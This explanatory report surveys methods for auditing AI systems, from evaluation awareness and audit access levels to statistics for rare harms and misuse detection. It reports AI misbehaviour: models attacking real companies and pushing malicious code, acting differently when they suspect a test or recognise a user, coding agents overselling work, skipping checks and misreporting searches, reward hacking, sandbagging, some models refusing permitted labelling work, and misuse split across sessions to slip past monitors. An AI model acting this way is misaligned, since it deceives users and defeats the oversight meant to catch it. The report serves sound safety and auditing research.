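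A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has tried to separate awareness of a test from its effect on behavior, using tools that read a model's internal state. It reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested on situations like the one in which it pressed a real developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5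 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of the evaluation.

An experiment from August 2026 is easier to interpret because the researchers changed only who the user appeared to be. Working with the nonprofit lab Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through the coding tool Claude Code, which passes the user's email address to the model. The identities were split equally among well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did tasks unrelated to the user: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chances on hard questions, grading other answers, and handling borderline requests.

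The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials, so an auditor would almost never notice the effect by reading it.

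Two of the four tasks measured the model's predictions about its own behaviour, which may differ from what it would do, and none of the results were clearly harmful. Still, the invented people with AI employers produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so an auditor who logs in with a work address may see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. Testing with invented users avoids this but, as Zhong and colleagues point out, misses any behaviour that depends on a real, important person. An auditor can run the same test under several identities to see whether the results change.

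Findings like these have led some people to prefer records of real use. Chiodo told Krywko that test environments aren't enough, and that auditors must also observe a model when it doesn't suspect it is being watched. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rely mainly on staged release, live records and incident handling, with pre-release tests as a necessary supplement. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity experiment, is unconvinced by random sampling of real conversations, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

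Both have a point, but about different risks. For harms that are already happening, such as wrong answers about voting, real conversations are the better evidence. An auditor can't sample a disaster that hasn't happened, so they have to stage it. Models can also be confused about what is real during real use. In the Anthropic incidents, models attacked real companies while writing that the companies were part of an exercise.

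In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. In replications of AISI's own incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

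### Checking whether the known record is complete

METR published an approach in October 2026 in which assessors first survey what is already known about a model's misbehaviour, then run staged tests to check whether that record understates the risk. The survey keeps the assessment close to what models have done, and the tests address Steinhardt's worry about problems that haven't appeared yet.

A record can understate the risk for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins. Monitors can also fail to flag an event, staff can fail to report one, or a model may never have had the opportunity to cause one. To survey the record, assessors need incident reports and transcripts, including those from the company's internal use of its models. To test the record, they need to search the raw data, question the people who run the monitors, and run new experiments on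 the model. An assessor who has only the company's summary can do very little of this testing.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic also shared extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It could redact non-public information from that review, but METR had the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

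The November review agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviews covered different sections of the report, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed the conclusions, but the November review does show readers where the gaps are.

Who controls publication affects how much a reader can infer from a missing finding or report. In an earlier pilot, METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it offered companies a "silent exit option". In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stands by its conclusions but asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

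### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need a quick way to tell how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of *frontier* developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available.

| Level | What the auditor does | Where it stood in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
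| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough independently to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technical and organisational. Brundage and colleagues want companies and funders to pay for research and trial audits that would make these levels possible. In the meantime, no audit can rule out that a determined company has deceived its auditor about something important. At AAL-1, a company might do this just by leaving out a document.

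At the higher levels, an auditor would examine model internals, training, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues scale this access to the audit's scope and target level. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's November review had some of what AAL-2 calls for, particularly the non-public data, but it covered one section of one report, not the whole company.

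Even an auditor who could see everything at a company might not be able to reach a firm conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science on whether humans could lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about that risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. This is less of a problem for everyday harms. An auditor with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot gives the right registration deadline, because the correct date is known.

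### Why findings need conditions and an expiry

After the voting test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If it did, the one-in-four figure may already be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change the model or the software around it and users change their habits. They recommend that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

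For the voting test, those conditions would include the version of each chatbot, the interface, whether web search was on, and the dates. Zhong and colleagues recorded theirs with unusual precision, fixing Claude Code at version 2.1.197 and setting June 16, 2026 as the date it reported to the model. Their results hold for that set-up. If a later version no longer gave the model the user's email address, that would be a reason to run the experiment again.

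Brundage and colleagues would check slow-changing conditions, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. They would use automated monitoring for conditions that change quickly, such as settings and the behaviour of the developer interface.

Vadlamani and colleagues want to base that monitoring on statistics, treating an audit as a continuous estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Suppose an audit found that at most 1% of a chatbot's answers about voting were wrong, and an auditor checks a random sample of new answers every day. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be run once. An auditor who ran it on each day's sample for a year would expect about 18 false alarms even if the chatbot never got worse.

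*Sequential* tests, a family of methods that Vadlamani and colleagues point to, avoid this by keeping a running score. In a simple version, the score starts at 1. Each wrong answer doubles it, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which shrinks it by about 1%. If exactly 1% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

so on average the score doesn't grow. If fewer answers are wrong, it tends to shrink. A theorem about such scores guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. A score of 20 is therefore good grounds for withdrawing the finding. If the error rate had been 3% from the start, the score would get there after roughly 300 answers on average.

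In the simple version, a long run of correct answers pushes the score close to zero, so a later decline takes much longer to detect. Monitors designed to detect a change avoid this by restarting the score whenever it falls below 1, but they will eventually raise a false alarm if they run long enough.

The arithmetic also depends on someone knowing which answers are wrong. That is easy for voting deadlines. For many other harms, as Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge, auditors learn the right answer late or never, and researchers often can't define "unsafe" precisely, only recognise it when they see it. If a classifier labels the answers, a change in its error rate can set off the alarm when the chatbot hasn't changed, or hide a real decline in the chatbot's behaviour.

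## Estimating how often harm occurs at the scale of deployment

A sequential test can show that a chatbot's error rate has risen above 1%, but somebody has to estimate the rate first. This is hard when the harm is rare. A test of ordinary size may not find a single case, and a program that searches millions of transcripts will wrongly flag some harmless ones, which can easily outnumber the real cases it finds.

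### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests and gets 1,000 safe answers. The model may never fail on requests like these, or it may fail occasionally and the tester was lucky. If the failure rate is p, the chance of that much luck is (1 − p)^1000. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For other test sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, a formula statisticians call the *rule of three*. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The clean test gives no reason to think the product fails that often, but the tester can't rule it out.

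Test designers can also use the rule to work out how many prompts they need. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, while ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can therefore rule out rates above about 0.6%. Kaur checked eight test suites this way and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

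Safety reports often claim that a new model fails half as often as the old one. A test with no failures is good evidence for that only if the old model failed fairly often. Going by Kaur's figures, 520 safe answers in a row are about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But they are only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they barely help distinguish those two rates. For harms that occur in fewer than about 14 in a million answers, even 100,000 safe answers in a row would be less than twice as likely if the rate were halved.

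Kaur's remedy is a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed set of questions about a 1-in-1,000 harm. If the team beat safe and unsafe models equally often, an auditor would learn nothing from its failure, however high its success rate. To apply this method, an auditor would have to know a real team's success rates against both kinds of model, which is difficult. A red team's result also mainly shows whether a determined attacker could get a harmful answer, while the auditor may want to know how often ordinary users get one.

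This arithmetic assumes the tests are independent. If a developer writes 50 questions and has a program reword each one 20 times, the set contains 1,000 requests, but the model may treat all 20 versions of a question alike. In that case the developer has effectively run only 50 tests, and the upper limit is about 6%. Failures in use can also be linked, particularly among copies of the same agent, so the daily average can be low even if a few days have many failures.

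### Testing on conversations people have had

The limit of 0.3% also applies only to requests like those in the test, and testers tend to write requests that look nothing like ordinary use. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, started from real conversations instead. Their method has four steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
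2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Language models grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast for the new model.
4. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the simulation's forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also had a conventional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. For those kinds, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for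 the conventional test.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better where rates had really changed, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11 cases, and those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real set-up, which better engineering could reduce.

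Using real conversations also largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests but classed only about 5% of real conversations as tests. It classed simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

An outside auditor without access to a company's records could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, though the test covered only ChatGPT. Neither source helps much with the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one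 million.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

OpenAI had 1.3 million conversations, too many for people to read, so it used *classifiers*, programs that label transcripts as harmful or harmless. Many classifiers are language models, and researchers often call these judges. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. How much these errors distort a count depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are actually harmful.

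Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A million transcripts would then divide up like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.6% of the flagged transcripts are harmful. An auditor who mistook the share of transcripts flagged, 5.1%, for the rate of harm would overstate that rate by a factor of about fifty.

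An auditor who knows both error rates can work back to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.00075 / 0.75 = 0.001, which is correct.

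But the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, and in practice the auditor can only estimate the false-positive rate. If the auditor estimates 4.9% when the rate is really 5%, the formula gives 2.3 harmful transcripts in 1,000, more than double the true figure. If the auditor estimates 5.1%, it gives a negative number.

To estimate the classifier's error rates, people label a *calibration set*, a sample of transcripts that the classifier has also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. With 1,000 harmless transcripts in the set, the interval in the example runs from zero to nearly 2%, almost twenty times the true rate. To narrow it to 0.05 percentage points either way, people would have to read about 1.3 million harmless transcripts. They could get the same precision without a classifier by reading about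 15,000 randomly chosen transcripts and counting the harmful ones.

The formula works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to security flaws in skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a check of 200 skills, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones, about the same accuracy as the classifier in the example. The corrected rate was 26.5%. Because only 200 skills were checked, that rate is uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a rate of 26% but would be far too large for a rate of 0.1%.

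When the sensitivity is barely higher than the false-positive rate, the formula's denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction then becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. If the two rates are equal, the classifier flags harmful and harmless transcripts equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

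A low flagged rate can be falsely reassuring if the classifier is insensitive. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. It flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, so the formula had nothing to correct. If the judge had caught a fifth of every kind of failure, an auditor could still infer from zero flags in 1,000 conversations that the true rate was below about 1.5%. But a judge that misses whole kinds of failure will keep missing them however many conversations it reads. The paper concludes that an auditor can learn nothing about the true rate from such a judge's near-zero flagged rate.

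For rare harms, an auditor can do better by using the classifier to choose what people read. In the example, people might read 2,000 flagged transcripts and 3,000 unflagged ones, each set picked at random. They would find about 32 harmful transcripts in the flagged sample, which suggests that there are about 800, give or take 280, among all the flagged transcripts. If they found none in the unflagged sample, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 950 among all the unflagged transcripts. The auditor could then report that the million transcripts probably include between 500 and 2,000 harmful ones. Reading 5,000 transcripts at random would give a somewhat wider range, about 300 to 2,300, and only about five harmful transcripts to study instead of 32.

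*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies a more refined version of this idea to content that breaks a platform's rules. Analysts give items that look risky a higher chance of selection, then weight each one less to compensate. The paper warns against measuring a classifier's errors on convenient examples, because the content that most people see may also be the hardest to label. The calibration examples should come from the same random sample as the estimate.

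### How well AI classifiers do

The classifier in the example performs about as well as the best current classifiers do on one kind of misbehaviour that is hard to detect. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five language models as classifiers on transcripts that METR had collected from agents doing test tasks. People had already labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all of the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

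The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real use. In most of those cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI classifiers aren't good enough when an auditor must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. They are right about estimation when the misbehaviour is common. When it occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a 5% false-positive rate makes the estimate nearly worthless, as the example showed. A stricter setting would help. If a classifier caught only half the harmful transcripts but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the harmless ones, a million transcripts would produce 500 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, few enough for people to read them all.

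In August 2026, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reported the results of running a classifier on 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. *Overselling* meant that the agent misled the user into thinking its work was better than it was, for example by saying that tests had passed when it had never run them. *Monitor evasion* meant that the agent weakened or skipped a check on its work without permission. Transluce counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

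| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce worked hardest to avoid false positives among the severe cases, which makes sense when rates are so low. Claude Fable drafted the labelling instructions from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised them. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and revised again. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that the behaviour was absent in each severe case, and reviewed the disagreements. Claude Opus 5 did the final labelling.

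Transluce gives no error rates for the finished classifier, so a reader would have to label some transcripts before applying the correction formula. Transluce's own sessions offer a rough check. The classifier flagged at most one of 3,671 as severe monitor evasion, so its false-positive rate on those sessions is unlikely to be much above 0.1%. If that rate held for SWE-chat too, nearly all of the 1.9% would be genuine. It may not hold, because many coding sessions have no required review for an agent to evade, and a group of sessions with few such reviews gives the classifier few chances to make a mistake.

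The 1.9% rate also depends heavily on one user, who accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because this user had given the agents explicit rules about code review. Without those cases the rate would be about 1.1%. An ordinary confidence interval for the SWE-chat rate, about 1.5% to 2.3%, treats every session as independent, so it doesn't account for one user contributing so many cases. About four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, so the rates mainly describe that model as used by people who shared their sessions. The difference in rates between the two groups of sessions is also a reason not to apply either rate to coding agents in general.

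### Forecasting beyond the sample

Classifiers can count only the harm already in the transcripts, but a developer who has run 1,000 tests without a failure may want to know what will happen over 100,000 uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by using the randomness in a model's answers. The same query may produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. They call a query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*.

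*Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when a model answers each of many queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the aggregate risk is about 63%, although a tester who tried any one of them would almost certainly see a safe answer.

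Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability by about the same proportion. This negative logarithm is large for unlikely events and zero for certain ones, so the highest probability rises as it shrinks.

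Suppose a developer's tests show that the top 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the developer can forecast the next two rows:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Negative log | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 6.91 | Measured |
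| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 | 3.07 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues take the logarithm a second time, giving each query a score of −ln(−ln p). In this example, the score rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so plotting it against the logarithm of that number gives a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. This method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line.

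By this forecast, the single worst of 100,000 queries would get a safe answer seven times out of eight. But the top 1% of the queries would produce about five harmful answers in total, and about half of those would come from queries with elicitation probabilities below 0.01. A developer who fixed only the worst queries would therefore leave much of the risk. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the top 1 query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would drop from 0.13 to 0.04.

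Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the same set. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

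The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the results. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but often extremely small. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

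The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for everyday use of an established product, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and users find new things to do with a more capable model. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses also means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody can run that many in advance to check. Repeating the forecast on fresh queries after release would reduce both problems, and Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring products this way.

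### Making rare outputs common enough to count

When the probability of eliciting a harmful answer is small, a tester may need thousands of answers to see one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

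*Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Suppose the copy answers harmfully one time in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

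In tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. This reduction depends on how closely the copy's harmful answers resemble the original's. If the copy rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Researchers also need to alter the model and see the probability it assigns to each word, so the method suits developers and people studying open-weight models. The method does not correct errors made by the classifier that labels the answers. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like about 1%.

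An accurate estimate for one request may also not apply to another. Angell and colleagues found that slightly rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An auditor therefore has to measure many requests and then forecast the risk for new ones, using methods like those of Jones and colleagues.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor with only black-box access can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. To study answers that are so long they waste computing power, for example, the auditor sends a batch of prompts, keeps the tenth that produced the longest answers, and looks for variations on those prompts that produce answers at least as long. Repeating the selection for four stages reaches a 1-in-10,000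 event, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers to estimate the probability of severe cases, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length, so that the auditor can tell which prompts come closer to producing it. A mathematical procedure also builds the prompts from text fragments in another model's vocabulary, and they look nothing like what users type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

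## Measuring misuse that is spread over many requests and accounts

Most estimates of how often harm occurs start with a person or a classifier judging whether a single transcript is harmful. An auditor could label every transcript correctly and still miss some misuse, because people can send several requests that each look harmless, to one model or to several, and combine the answers into something harmful.

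### What makes misuse scalable

*Scalable misuse* is deliberate harmful use that AI makes cheap enough to repeat many times or across many targets. Suppose a swindler has $1,000 to spend. Writing a personal message by hand costs $10 in labour, so the swindler sends 100 messages and, at a success rate of 1%, finds one victim. If a language model cuts the cost to one cent per message, the same money pays for 100,000 messages. Even if the success rate falls to 0.1%, the swindler finds 100 victims instead of one.

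AI can also reduce the skill and effort each attempt takes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how people who made sexual fakes of a real person used to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the image in private, and then post it elsewhere. With Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, a user could do all of this with one public reply to someone's photo.

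Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar change in hacking. Individual criminals attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic judges would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the hacking cases as existing kinds of attack made cheaper.

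### Measuring uplift

Some of this misuse would have happened without AI. *Uplift* is how much more a misuser achieves with a given system than with what was available anyway. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate with what was available anyway.

Their baseline is a weak open-weight model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. If the baseline can complete 80% of the tasks, the uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points, however capable the system is. Brown and colleagues found that most models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, once refusals were removed. A test that easy can show which models comply, but it is almost useless for measuring uplift.

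To get harder tasks, Brown and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions about biology and computer security. They kept a question only if capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused to give it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some security questions passed. When they put the biology questions to GPT-5 directly, it refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right, so someone trying to misuse it would have done better with the weak model. When they spread the work over several requests, the success rate was 50.6%. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, so a large part of that score was uplift.

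The figure applies to tasks chosen because weak models fail at them, and a typical misuser may want something much easier. Because the test had only 50 questions, the figure is also uncertain by about 14 points either way. The main baseline was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and people can now download far better ones. Repeating the test with a current baseline might show less uplift from the same system. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also very different from causing harm.

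By this formula, the swindler's uplift is −0.9 points, even though there are a hundred times as many victims, because the formula measures the success of each attempt and leaves out the number of attempts. For scalable misuse, an auditor also needs to know what an attempt costs and how many people the misuser can reach. Anthropic's investigators judge uplift more broadly, by an operation's speed, scale and depth. Their approach can account for the swindler's additional victims, but it relies on judgement because nobody can observe how the same criminals would have done without AI.

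### Detectors that keep a history

If no single request is harmful, a detector has to analyze more than individual requests, such as an account's whole history, a cluster of linked accounts, or the pattern across all users.

Brown and colleagues tested how much an account's history helps detect misuse. Their detector scores every request from a user, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. They measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Adding the history raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small safety classifier that the researchers had trained on similar attacks, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger general model, Llama-3-70B. Both detectors did worse when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's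 history.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much less effective a monitor is when it reads each session separately. They gave nine models two harmful projects. The average success rate was 18.7% when the model saw the whole project at once and 37.4% when each session contained only a piece. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were about as resistant either way.

Their detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and the detector ticks off a component when a session produces it. If a list has five components and the threshold is 60%, the detector flags a user who has obtained any three, even months apart. A summary of the user's history might have dropped the first component as unimportant. But the ticks never expire, and many components, such as a login page or code that sends email, have ordinary uses. A web developer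 with a long history could collect several of them through legitimate work. Isak and Dressman tested their detectors on 336 scenarios balanced between harmful and harmless, so the results don't show how many honest customers a company would flag in real use, where almost everyone is harmless. The experts' lists also can't cover misuse that nobody has thought of.

Later monitors have scored higher, but with all the pieces in one transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harm divided over several requests. This can't be compared directly with the 0.86 reported by Brown and colleagues, because their detector had to connect separate requests. In the 2026 transcripts, a language model wrote both the agents' replies and the results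 from their tools.

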